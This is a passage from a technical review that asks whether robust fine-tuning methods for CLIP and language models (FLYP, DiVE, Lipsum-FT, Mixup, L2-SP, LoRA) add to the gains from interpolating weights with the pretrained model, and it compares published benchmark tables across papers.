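In the first row, Lipsum-FT leads by 1.7 points. The closest match in ImageNet accuracy is between Lipsum-FT with TPGM, at 82.8%, and the plain model with TPGM-C at strength 0.1, at 82.9%. There the lead is 1.0 points. It falls to about half a point near 81.5% on ImageNet and disappears near 77%. Lipsum-FT followed by TPGM is also no better than Lipsum-FT followed by ordinary interpolation, which reaches about the same 63.5% at the same ImageNet accuracy. (TPGM set its limits on the same ImageNet images that Nam and colleagues used to measure accuracy, so the ImageNet figures in this table are slightly flattering.)

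In Nam and colleagues' DomainNet experiment, with photographs as the reference data, the two gains overlap almost completely. Each cell again gives reference accuracy, then the shift average.

| α | Plain fine-tuning | Lipsum-FT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88.6 / 55.3 | 89.0 / 59.1 |
| 0.9 | 88.8 / 57.0 | 88.8 / 59.6 |
| 0.8 | 88.8 / 58.3 | 88.5 / 60.0 |
| 0.7 | 88.6 / 59.4 | 88.1 / 60.2 |
| 0.6 | 88.3 / 60.0 | 87.7 / 60.3 |
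| 0.5 | 87.8 / 60.5 | 87.1 / 60.3 |

Without interpolation, Lipsum-FT leads plain fine-tuning by 3.8 points under shift, but the lead shrinks to a little over 1 point when both models are at 88.8% on photographs. Near 88.3% the two are equal, and below that plain fine-tuning is level or very slightly ahead. With TPGM-C at its strongest setting, both models average 60.1% under shift at about 88% on photographs. A developer willing to give up half a point on photographs could therefore skip Lipsum-FT here without losing accuracy under shift.

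### Other training-time methods against the same curve

The interpolated plain model is also a useful baseline for judging the other training-time methods that Nam and colleagues ran on ImageNet. In the last column, values they did not measure are estimated from a straight line between neighbouring rows.

| Method | ImageNet | Four shifts | Plain model interpolated to the same ImageNet accuracy |
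|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | 82.9 | 57.3 | 61.8 |
| Running average of weights | 83.0 | 58.0 | 61.4 |
| Static self-distillation | 83.1 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| CAR-FT | 83.2 | 59.4 | 59.3 |

All four beat plain fine-tuning under shift, but none clearly beats plain fine-tuning followed by interpolation. Each method appears at only one setting, however. For self-distillation, Nam and colleagues tried six penalty strengths from 0.1 to 5 and used the weakest, and a stronger penalty might have come closer to the interpolation curve. (The comparison in the TRACER paper lists the same four shifted scores for static self-distillation but 82.1% on ImageNet instead of 83.1%. The lower figure is probably a copying error, in which case the method did not lose ImageNet accuracy after all.)

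Asadollahzadeh and colleagues did not interpolate any of the models in their tables, including TRACER, which trains with a teacher averaged over the whole training path. The only post-hoc method they include is Model Stock. But their results for plain fine-tuning match those of Nam and colleagues, whose interpolated model can therefore serve as the missing baseline.

TRACER leads plain fine-tuning by 8.4 points on the four shifts, at the same ImageNet accuracy of 82.8%. It leads the interpolated plain model at that accuracy by 3.2 points, so interpolation could have provided more than half of TRACER's advantage without any change to the training. As with Lipsum-FT, the lead over the interpolated model shrinks at lower ImageNet accuracy. With a penalty of λ = 10, TRACER scores 80.5% on ImageNet and 64.7% under shift, which is 1.2 points above the shift accuracy of the interpolated plain model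 at 80.9% on ImageNet. We can't tell from these figures whether interpolation would improve TRACER further.

### What a sound test needs

Testing whether two gains add up requires four kinds of model: plain fine-tuning, each method alone, and both together. The last three should each be measured across a range of settings, giving a whole curve. Nam and colleagues varied α but show Lipsum-FT at only one penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might have reached the same results as interpolating afterwards. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues varied the penalty but not α. Neither paper includes an interpolated baseline in its main table. Nam and colleagues plot one for DomainNet in the main text, but put the ImageNet plot and all the exact numbers in an appendix.

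Leaving out the interpolated baseline can change the conclusion. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model fine-tuned on bird species scored 35.8 on those species and 15.1 on a held-out bird dataset. A training-time method called SSR scored 40.4 and 16.9, but interpolating the model trained without SSR at α = 0.5 raised its scores to 41.7 and 17.0. This shows that interpolation can replace SSR in this case. It doesn't show whether their gains add up, because the comparison didn't include SSR with interpolation.

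The baseline also needs to be tuned as carefully as the new method, and for accuracy after interpolation. Before interpolation, the plain ViT-B/16 that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned was less accurate than Nam and colleagues' on both ImageNet and the four shifts. Yet at α = 0.5 it scored 81.7% on ImageNet and 64.4% under shift. Its accuracy under shift was half a point higher than that of Lipsum-FT with interpolation, at nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, and about 1 point higher than that of Nam and colleagues' interpolated plain model. The settings used for plain fine-tuning may therefore matter as much as adding Lipsum-FT.

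Comparisons between laboratories are only rough. Even for the zero-shot model, which involves no fine-tuning, accuracy on ImageNet-A is 52.1% in Nam and colleagues' paper and 50.0% in Asadollahzadeh and colleagues'. The two papers' figures for CAR-FT's average accuracy under shift also differ by 3.6 points, although its ImageNet accuracy is almost the same in both. As a result, CAR-FT only matches plain interpolation in Nam and colleagues' figures but is well ahead of it in Asadollahzadeh and colleagues'. A difference of a point or two means little unless one group trained and tested all the models in the same way.

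Comparing whole curves avoids having to choose α, but a developer eventually has to pick one model. In a fair test, the developer chooses α without labels from the shifted data, for example by using the default of 0.5 or by taking the smallest α whose reference accuracy is within, say, half a point of the best. In Nam and colleagues' ImageNet results, the second rule selects α = 0.7 for the plain model and 0.9 for Lipsum-FT, and the combination leads by 1.1 points under shift.

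Many experimenters choose α on the test sets instead. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), a paper on fashion product search, tried ten values and kept the one with the largest worst-case margin over the two original models on the evaluation benchmarks. It argues that the risk of overfitting is minimal because α is a single number. That is reasonable if the gain is large. But for Wortsman and colleagues' ViT-B/16, picking the best α for each shifted dataset added 0.9 points over α = 0.5, more than twice the lead that Lipsum-FT kept at 80.9% on ImageNet.

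Telling differences this small from chance also requires several training runs. At the settings where the lead was 0.4 points, Nam and colleagues' five runs varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points on each shifted dataset, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the lead. The bird comparison used only one run and a coarse set of α values, and its 0.1-point difference on the held-out birds could easily be chance.

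A result can also depend on the particular test examples, which repeating the training does not reveal. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) accounted for variation from both training runs and test items in experiments on video search. They trained each model three times, then repeatedly drew random samples of the runs and test items to estimate how much the difference between two models could vary. They compared the models on the same samples, so an unusually hard set of test items would affect both. They caution that three runs give only a rough idea of the variation between runs.

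## Which robustly fine-tuned image models still gain from interpolation?

After interpolation, Lipsum-FT kept only a small part of its lead over plain fine-tuning. Among other robustly trained CLIP models, some gain almost nothing more from interpolation under distribution shift, while others gain more than 9 points. The gain seems to depend on how the training works as well as on how robust the model already is. Interpolation adds little after training that holds a model close to the pretrained one, but it can still give almost its full gain after training that improves the fine-tuned model in some other way.

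### FLYP, LP-FT and L2-SP

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with several methods, including FLYP, which keeps CLIP's contrastive pretraining loss. They interpolated every model, including the baselines. For each model, they tried ten values of α and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out ImageNet images. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then average accuracy across the five distribution shifts. Both are percentages averaged over five runs.

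| Training | Without interpolation | With interpolation | Gain under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 79.9 / 57.2 | 80.0 / 58.3 | 1.1 |
| Plain, end to end | 81.4 / 54.8 | 82.5 / 61.3 | 6.5 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 / 57.9 | 82.2 / 61.4 | 3.5 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.1 / 61.8 | 1.3 |
| FLYP | 82.6 / 60.2 | 82.9 / 63.2 | 3.0 |

(The paper's main table gives 58.9% under shift for interpolated L2-SP, but the model's scores on the five datasets average 61.4%. The lower figure is its score on ObjectNet alone, so it is probably a copying error.)

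The four end-to-end methods range from 54.8% to 60.5% under shift before interpolation, and from 61.3% to 63.2% after it. Interpolation therefore removes about two thirds of the difference between the best and the worst.

With interpolation, L2-SP's lead over plain fine-tuning under distribution shift shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.1, and L2-SP is 0.3 points behind on ImageNet. LP-FT's lead under shift shrinks from 5.7 points to 0.5, and it is 0.4 points behind on ImageNet. A slightly smaller α could probably close the plain model's 0.5-point gap with LP-FT. On the curve that Wortsman and colleagues measured for the same network, lowering α from 0.7 to 0.6 reduced ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 points and raised accuracy under shift by 1.3. L2-SP and LP-FT therefore look like substitutes for interpolation.

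Interpolating both models also shrinks FLYP's lead under shift, from 5.4 points to 1.9, but the interpolated FLYP model is 0.4 points ahead on ImageNet as well. Goyal and colleagues plotted the whole range of α, and FLYP's curve lies above the others at every level of ImageNet accuracy. Combining FLYP with interpolation therefore helps more than either does alone, but by less than the sum of their separate gains. Under shift, FLYP alone gains 5.4 points over plain fine-tuning, interpolation alone gains 6.5, and the two together gain 8.4. More than half of FLYP's remaining lead comes from ImageNet-A, where it is 4.9 points ahead of the interpolated plain model. On the other four datasets it leads by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

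FLYP and LP-FT were about equally accurate under shift before interpolation, but FLYP gained more than twice as much from it. A model's robustness after training is therefore not enough to predict how much it will gain from interpolation. One possible reason for FLYP's larger gain is that a FLYP model still classifies images by comparing them with captions, as the pretrained model does, so its weights may combine better with the pretrained weights. The experiment does not test this.

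FLYP also had the best interpolation curve on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION data, and when training used only 4, 16 or 32 images per class. Under distribution shift, interpolated FLYP was 1.5 points more accurate than interpolated LP-FT with 4 images per class, and 0.8 points more accurate with 16. Adding a cross-entropy term to FLYP's loss lowered the whole curve.

The quality of the pretrained model matters here too. When Goyal and colleagues used one caption template instead of 80, every interpolated model became slightly less accurate, but FLYP without interpolation did not. The single template had made the zero-shot classifier weaker, and interpolation carried part of that weakness into the combined models.

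### FLYP on wildlife and satellite images

On iWildCam's wildlife photographs, zero-shot CLIP is weak, and interpolation at α = 0.5 made every model in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* worse. Goyal and colleagues avoided such losses by choosing α on held-out reference data, which lets a developer keep the fine-tuned model if interpolation does not help. With α chosen this way, plain fine-tuning and L2-SP gained nothing, but LP-FT rose from 49.7 to 50.2 on the reference data and from 34.7 to 35.7 under shift. FLYP rose from 52.2 to 52.5 on the reference data and from 35.6 to 37.1 under shift.

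Under distribution shift, FLYP's lead over plain fine-tuning therefore grew with interpolation, from 0.6 points to 2.1. But the 95% confidence interval for FLYP's score under shift is ±1.2 points, so the size of this increase is uncertain.

Goyal and colleagues also used FLYP to fine-tune the larger ViT-L/14@336px. With interpolation, it reached 59.9 on the iWildCam reference data and 46.0 under shift, which they describe as the highest reported scores. Wortsman and colleagues had already reached 55.8 and 46.1 on the same network with plain fine-tuning and interpolation at α = 0.5. FLYP therefore scored about 4 points higher on the reference data but no higher under shift.

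Goyal and colleagues found no gain from interpolation on FMoW's satellite images when they chose α by reference accuracy. FLYP alone scored 41.3 in the worst region, compared with 39.2 for plain fine-tuning. A fixed α of 0.5 had gained 3.5 points on this shift with the larger network, so choosing α by reference accuracy may have hidden a gain here.

### DiVE and accuracy on other tasks

DiVE adds a penalty to FLYP that encourages feature vectors to move together. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet while computing this penalty on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. For interpolation, they tried α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the value with the best accuracy on held-out ImageNet data.

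They also tested each model on ten other classification tasks, such as recognising flowers, aircraft, pets and land use, without training it on any of them. The last column gives the average over these tasks.

| Method | ImageNet | Five shifts | Ten other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| FLYP | 82.2 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| FLYP, interpolated | 82.5 | 62.3 | 57.3 |
| ARF | 82.7 | 61.3 | 55.6 |
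| DiVE | 82.5 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| DiVE, interpolated | 82.6 | 63.5 | 64.6 |

Under distribution shift, interpolation adds 2.8 points to FLYP's accuracy but only 0.3 to DiVE's. On the other tasks, it adds 7.8 points to FLYP and 0.9 to DiVE. DiVE therefore already provides most of the gain that interpolation gives FLYP. Combining the two methods still helps, because interpolated DiVE beats interpolated FLYP by 1.2 points under shift at almost the same ImageNet accuracy, and it is slightly better than DiVE alone on all three measures. DiVE's accuracy under shift varied by about 0.1 points between three training runs, so the 0.3-point gain is probably not pure chance. However, a slightly stronger DiVE penalty might have produced the same gain.

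DiVE helps most on the other tasks. Fine-tuning with FLYP lowers average accuracy there by 16.5 points, and interpolation recovers just under half of that loss. DiVE loses only 2.3 points without interpolation, and when both models are interpolated it is still 7.3 points more accurate than FLYP. A developer who only needs accuracy on ImageNet classes under shift has less reason to use DiVE. It beats FLYP by 3.7 points there, but interpolating FLYP gains 2.8 points with no further training. One pass through ImageNet took 59 minutes with DiVE and 36 with FLYP, and DiVE needed almost three times as much memory.

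ARF (anchor-based robust fine-tuning) also builds on FLYP and trains on captioned web images, with a second contrastive loss. Without interpolation, it scores 1 point lower than interpolated FLYP under distribution shift and 1.7 points lower on the other tasks, but 0.2 points higher on ImageNet. Suzuki and colleagues lacked ARF's code and used its published scores, so they did not interpolate it. Whether interpolation would improve ARF remains open.

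These figures do not compare well with those from other laboratories. FLYP scores 59.5% under shift in this experiment and 60.2% in the original one, and nearly the whole difference comes from ObjectNet, where the two groups report 54.8% and 58.7%. On each of the other four datasets they agree to within 0.3 points. The groups probably prepared or scored the ObjectNet images differently. Comparing DiVE's 63.2% with the 63.2% that Goyal and colleagues report for interpolated FLYP would therefore make DiVE look worse than it is. (There is a further puzzle about the network. Suzuki and colleagues describe it as a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-400M, but their zero-shot scores on ImageNet and all five shifts are identical to those of OpenAI's model.)

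### Masked-image distillation

*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest case of a robustly trained model that interpolation barely helps. Its method distils the pretrained model's features on images with some patches replaced. The most robust version replaces patches covering the main object with patches from a single other image.

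The table lists ImageNet accuracy, followed by average accuracy on the five shifts. The distillation results are averaged over three runs, and the interpolated models use α = 0.5.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4 / 48.7 | 68.3 / 58.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 75.9 / 44.2 | 80.7 / 52.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning, interpolated | 76.6 / 52.4 | 81.7 / 63.0 |
| Distillation on unaltered images | 76.9 / 51.3 | |
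| Distillation on altered images | 77.5 / 53.1 | 82.4 / 63.3 |

Distillation on altered images does slightly better than interpolation on both measures with both networks. On ViT-B/32, it was about 2 points ahead on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A but slightly behind on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Xiao and colleagues took this as a sign that the two methods improve different aspects of robustness, which gave them a reason to combine the methods.

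Interpolating the robustly fine-tuned model with the pretrained one helped little. Across the full range of α, accuracy under shift improved only when α was close to 1, and even then ImageNet accuracy fell. The usual default of α = 0.5 made the model worse on both measures, whereas it had improved both after plain fine-tuning.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that their training may move the weights out of the low-loss region that contains the pretrained model and most models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. If so, interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights would cross a region of higher loss. This is possible because the distillation loss constrains the model's features, not its weights, so the weights could move far while the features stay similar. Xiao and colleagues do not test this directly.

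The best α can be near 1 even without a barrier, because the training may already have brought the model to about the point where interpolation would have taken a plainly fine-tuned one, so interpolating further overshoots. In a linear model, distillation from the pretrained model on the training images is the same operation as interpolation. If distillation has already had the same effect as interpolating at α = 0.5, interpolating again at 0.5 leaves the model only a quarter of the way from the pretrained weights to the plainly fine-tuned ones. On the curve for the largest CLIP model, going from α = 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.3 lowers ImageNet accuracy by about 2 to 4 points and hardly changes average accuracy under shift, which is close to the pattern here.

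Other results also favour this simpler explanation. Distillation on unaltered images, the version closest to the linear theory, scored close to the interpolated plain model, 0.3 points higher on ImageNet and 1.1 lower under shift. Lipsum-FT, which also limits changes to the image vectors, behaved similarly when interpolated. Its halfway model scored 79.6% on ImageNet, well above the roughly 76% on a straight line between the two end models' scores, so there was no barrier there.

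The simpler explanation is not complete either. If distillation on altered images had exactly the same effect as interpolation, it would not be better on some datasets and worse on others. Measuring the halfway model's accuracy would help settle this. A score below the average of the two endpoint models would point to a barrier, while a score above it would suggest that the model had only moved back too far.

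Xiao and colleagues also tried to combine the methods in a different way. Instead of averaging the finished model, they used an interpolated plain model as a second teacher during training:

1. Fine-tune CLIP in the ordinary way and interpolate the result with the pretrained weights at α = 0.5.
2. Start again from the pretrained weights and train on altered images as before.
3. During this second run, add a penalty on the difference between the class probabilities of the student and those of the interpolated model.

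Dividing both models' scores by 10 before comparing the probabilities slightly improved accuracy, both on ImageNet and under shift. The division makes the probabilities more even, which gives the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes more influence. The interpolated teacher also greatly improved plain fine-tuning, but the result was still worse than distillation on altered images without that teacher.

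Training a student on an interpolated model can therefore help even when averaging the weights directly does not. But the procedure requires an extra fine-tuning run, and the student learns from a second, separately trained network, so some of the small gain may come from that network rather than from interpolation.

### Label smoothing and Mixup

The methods so far aim to preserve knowledge from pretraining. Lin and colleagues instead targeted the fine-tuned model's overconfidence under distribution shift. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with two common techniques that reduce overconfidence, then averaged the resulting weights with the pretrained ones. They call the combination BANG, for balanced averaging.

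Label smoothing changes the target the model learns to predict. With a strength of 0.1, the correct class has a target probability of about 0.9 instead of 1, and the other classes share the rest. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels, so an image that is 70% dog and 30% cat has a target of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat. Neither technique uses the pretrained model.

Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then average accuracy across the five shifts. The plain results, at α = 0.5, are from Wortsman and colleagues. Lin and colleagues followed the same training settings.

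| Fine-tuning | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 | 9.2 |
| With random colour changes | 81.4 / 54.2 | 81.7 / 63.4 | 9.2 |
| With label smoothing | 82.0 / 54.3 | 82.1 / 63.9 | 9.6 |
| With Mixup | 83.0 / 56.8 | 81.5 / 64.7 | 7.9 |
| With both | 82.7 / 56.8 | 81.5 / 64.9 | 8.1 |

Label smoothing raises the averaged model's accuracy under shift by 0.9 points, and Mixup raises it by 1.7. Using both raises it by 1.9 points but lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.2. The plain model could not match this with a different α, because its average accuracy under shift peaks at 63.5%. The two techniques therefore add to the gain from interpolation. As with FLYP, the largest gain is on ImageNet-A, where the averaged model trained with both techniques reaches 57.9%, compared with 52.2% for the averaged plain model.

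Averaging lowers the Mixup model's ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points, whereas it raised the plain model's by 0.4. A larger α would probably recover some of that accuracy while losing some of the gain under shift, but Lin and colleagues do not report results for other values of α.

It is less certain that lower confidence caused the improvement. The Mixup model was already 3 points better than the plain one under shift before averaging and kept a little over half of that lead afterward, so a better fine-tuned model is enough to explain the better average. Label smoothing is a cleaner test, because it improved the fine-tuned model by only 0.5 points under shift and the averaged model by 0.9. That difference fits the confidence explanation, but it is small, and stronger smoothing did not increase it. At strengths of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the averaged model scored 63.6%, 63.9%, 63.7% and 63.4%.

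It is also unclear whether the baseline for label smoothing was trained without it. Xiao and colleagues note that the original interpolation experiments used label smoothing and their own training did not. If the plain model in the table was trained with some, comparing it with the smoothed models does not isolate the effect of label smoothing.

Lin and colleagues also tried three ordinary alterations to the training images (flipping, rotating and recolouring). None reduced overconfidence, and they raised the averaged model's accuracy under shift by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Lin and colleagues take this as support for their explanation. But the alterations also changed the fine-tuned model's accuracy under shift by half a point or less before averaging, so the result fits the alternative explanation equally well.

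### A penalty on complexity

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, reached a similar result with a penalty that favours simple functions. During training, they take two images and blend them in several proportions t between 0 and 1. They record how the model's output changes with t and fit a sum of polynomials to it:

c₀ + c₁T₁(t) + c₂T₂(t) + ...

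Here T₁ is a straight line, and each later polynomial has a higher degree and bends more often. The penalty, called the effective degree, is the sum of k|cₖ| over all degrees k. If c₁ = 0.3, c₂ = 0.1 and the rest are zero, the penalty is 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5. An output that changes abruptly or wavers between the two images needs larger high-degree terms and so has a higher penalty. Mixup trains on the same kind of blended image but requires the output to match a blend of the two labels.

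On CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over three runs, the penalty raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2% and average accuracy on the five shifts from 53.7% to 55.3%. On ViT-B/32 it raised the shift average from 44.0% to 45.3%. These gains are modest compared with the 9 points that interpolation adds to a plain ViT-B/16, so the penalty would be a poor replacement.

Interpolation works better in addition to the penalty than in place of it. Zhang and colleagues interpolated both the penalised and the plain model over the full range of α, and the penalised model gave the better trade-off everywhere except at α = 0, where both are the pretrained model. They show this only in a plot and don't report the size of the lead. The experiment is one of the few to compare two complete curves, and it shows that the gains from the two methods add up and don't just come from a convenient choice of α.

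However, Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty may fail under distribution shift when a simple feature is unreliable, such as a background colour that happens to match the label. A penalty on complexity could then encourage the model to rely on that feature.

### CaRot and the choice of α by calibration

For several other methods, the published comparisons do not show whether interpolation would add to the method's gains. Morelli and colleagues, for example, use results from earlier papers to compare interpolation, as a separate method, with CAR-FT, CaRot and the newer StarFT. This comparison can show which single method is best, but not whether interpolating the CaRot model would improve it.

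*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2023), which introduced CaRot, combines CaRot and competing methods with interpolation. For each method, it chooses the α with the lowest calibration error on ImageNet, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. This suits the paper's aim of producing models whose confidence users can trust, but it is a poor way to test whether interpolation's accuracy gains add to those from training. The α with the best calibration need not have the best accuracy, and it may lie at a different point on each method's interpolation curve.

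CaRot would be an informative case because it combines self-distillation with a contrastive loss like FLYP's. The distillation results suggest that interpolation would add little to CaRot, while the FLYP results suggest that it would add more.

### Results side by side

Methods whose aim is closer to that of interpolation keep less of their lead over plain fine-tuning after interpolation. L2-SP and LP-FT lose nearly all of it, FLYP keeps about a third, and Mixup keeps more than half. Label smoothing's small lead grows. These shares are rough because the interpolated models do not have exactly the same ImageNet accuracy and the experiments choose α differently.

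Each pair of numbers in the table gives accuracy on the reference data, then accuracy under shift. For iWildCam, both numbers are F1 scores rather than accuracy. The baseline is an interpolated model from the same comparison, trained without that row's method. It was trained with FLYP in DiVE's row and with plain fine-tuning in every other row.

| Method | Network and data | Choice of α | Alone | Interpolated | Interpolated baseline | Outcome |
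|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Reference accuracy | 81.6 / 57.9 | 82.2 / 61.4 | 82.5 / 61.3 | Substitutes |
| LP-FT | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Reference accuracy | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.1 / 61.8 | 82.5 / 61.3 | Probably substitutes |
| FLYP | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Reference accuracy | 82.6 / 60.2 | 82.9 / 63.2 | 82.5 / 61.3 | Gains add up |
| FLYP | ViT-B/16, iWildCam | Reference score | 52.2 / 35.6 | 52.5 / 37.1 | 48.1 / 35.0 | Gains probably add up |
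| DiVE | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Reference accuracy | 82.5 / 63.2 | 82.6 / 63.5 | 82.5 / 62.3 | Gains add up, but interpolation adds little |
| Masked-image distillation | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | Full range | 77.5 / 53.1 | Plotted only | 76.6 / 52.4 | Substitutes near α = 1, conflict at 0.5 |
| Label smoothing | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.5 | 82.0 / 54.3 | 82.1 / 63.9 | 81.7 / 63.0 | Gains add up |
| Mixup | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.5 | 83.0 / 56.8 | 81.5 / 64.7 | 81.7 / 63.0 | Gains add up under shift |
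| Complexity penalty | CLIP, ImageNet | Full range | 82.2 / 55.3 (ViT-B/16) | Plotted only | Plotted only | Gains add up |

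## Do the gains add up in language models and video retrieval?

In the image experiments, a shift usually meant new pictures of the same classes. Experiments with language models and video retrieval mostly measure whether a model keeps abilities from pretraining that the fine-tuning data do not exercise. Researchers usually call the loss of such abilities forgetting. For example, they might test a model's general knowledge after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. Among the image experiments, the ten other classification tasks in the DiVE paper came closest to measuring forgetting.

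Here the pretrained model is normally better at the old tasks and the fine-tuned model at the new one, so a good average may keep most of both abilities without beating both models on any task. To show that two methods' gains add up, the combination still has to beat each method alone over a range of settings.

### Instruction tuning

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on Dolly, a dataset of instructions with example answers for tasks such as summarising, classifying and brainstorming. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which GPT-4 grades the model's answers from 1 to 10. They trained some models with an L2-SP penalty, which pulls the weights toward their pretrained values, and others with a penalty on the size of the weights, which pulls them toward zero. They then averaged the penalised models with the pretrained ones.

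| Fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty toward zero | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| L2-SP | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Penalty toward zero, then averaging | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| L2-SP, then averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

The penalties alone raise the score by 0.07 to 0.24. Averaging improves every penalised model by another 0.07 to 0.29, even on the kind of task the model was tuned for.

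The table has no averaged model trained without a penalty, so it cannot show whether the penalty adds anything to averaging. The plain Llama model might also have scored 5.96 after averaging, in which case the penalty would have added nothing. Something similar happened with CLIP on ImageNet, where L2-SP's lead over plain fine-tuning almost disappeared after interpolation. The theorem by Hao and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it predicts a gain on the new task only if the penalty is too weak, and nobody knows the right strength for these models. The experiment tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.01.

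There is weak evidence that the gains from averaging and L2-SP overlap. L2-SP pulls the weights in the same direction as averaging does, and on Llama and Qwen, averaging added only 0.07 and 0.16 after L2-SP, compared with 0.12 and 0.29 after the penalty toward zero. On Gemma, averaging added 0.24 after either penalty.

Differences this small could be chance. When Hao and colleagues repeated one of the averaged Llama models with five random seeds, its score ranged from 5.84 to 6.01, with a standard deviation of 0.06. They consider this variation small compared with the gaps in the table, and it is for most of the gains on Qwen and Gemma. But the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, as large as one of the two gains from averaging on Llama. All six gains are positive, which is better evidence than any one of them alone.

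The choice of α was fairer than in many image experiments. Hao and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose among them by the loss on 600 separate conversations. The search left out α = 1, so averaging could have lowered the scores. However, GPT-4 wrote those conversations from MT-Bench examples, so the settings may suit this test better than others.

Hao and colleagues measured forgetting with MMLU, which has questions from 57 subjects, and Commonsense-QA, which tests everyday knowledge. They plotted many Llama models' scores on these tests against their MT-Bench scores. Among the models without averaging, those with high MT-Bench scores had forgotten more. The averaged models forgot less at similar MT-Bench scores, especially with α above 0.5. But the plots, like the table, include no averaged models trained without L2-SP.

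Averaging also helped after LoRA, which already limits forgetting by itself. The results are for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | MT-Bench | Commonsense-QA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP, then averaging | 5.85 | 74.5 | 64.0 |
| LoRA | 5.83 | 73.7 | 65.3 |
| LoRA, then averaging | 5.99 | 73.9 | 65.3 |

LoRA alone did about as well on MT-Bench as L2-SP followed by averaging. Averaging the LoRA model raised its MT-Bench score by 0.16 but hardly changed the other two scores, so averaging here mainly improved performance on the new task and restored little of the old knowledge.

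### Preference training

Developers often train language models further on human preferences, so that they give more helpful and less harmful answers. This can weaken other abilities, a cost known as the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared averaging with many ways of reducing it. (The first author, Yong Lin, also led the work on spurious features described earlier.)

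The researchers started from OpenLLaMA-3B, which they had already tuned on conversations. In each round of preference training, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the model trained on the best ones. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined.

Lin and colleagues plotted reward against each of these abilities for averaging, early stopping, L1 and L2 penalties on the change in the weights, LoRA and distillation, most of them at several settings. Averaging the models from before and after preference training gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. They also tried mixing pretraining text into the training data, up to four times as much as the preference data. This preserved reading comprehension better than averaging did, but it was worse for common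 sense and translation. Averaging is therefore a strong baseline, but Lin and colleagues tested each method separately, so their results do not show which gains add up.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closer to a combined test. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. They trained with penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and found that averaging reduced forgetting with a much smaller loss of reward than a stronger penalty did. Below 0.05, training collapsed before it reached its highest reward, so the model they averaged was presumably also trained with a weak penalty. If so, a weak penalty followed by averaging beat a strong penalty. Liu and colleagues' equivalence does not rule this out, because it is exact only for mixing outputs.

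Averaging also helped two public models, Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma, which their developers had trained with DPO. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and its loss includes a similar penalty. Lin and colleagues averaged each model with its version from before DPO, using separate values of α for the early, middle and late layers.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
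|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.3 | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Every score rises, though some by very little. Averaging can evidently add to a built-in penalty, but a different penalty strength might have given the same gain. (The averaged models used a mean α of 0.2. By the paper's formula, this gives the preference-trained model only a fifth of the weight, which is surprisingly little for a model that keeps its full win rate. The figure may really be the other model's share.)

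The early layers seem to matter most. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, both the reward and the other abilities improved. The same happened with PPO and DPO. They attribute this to early layers holding basic features, such as representations of words, that old and new tasks share.

### Reasoning models

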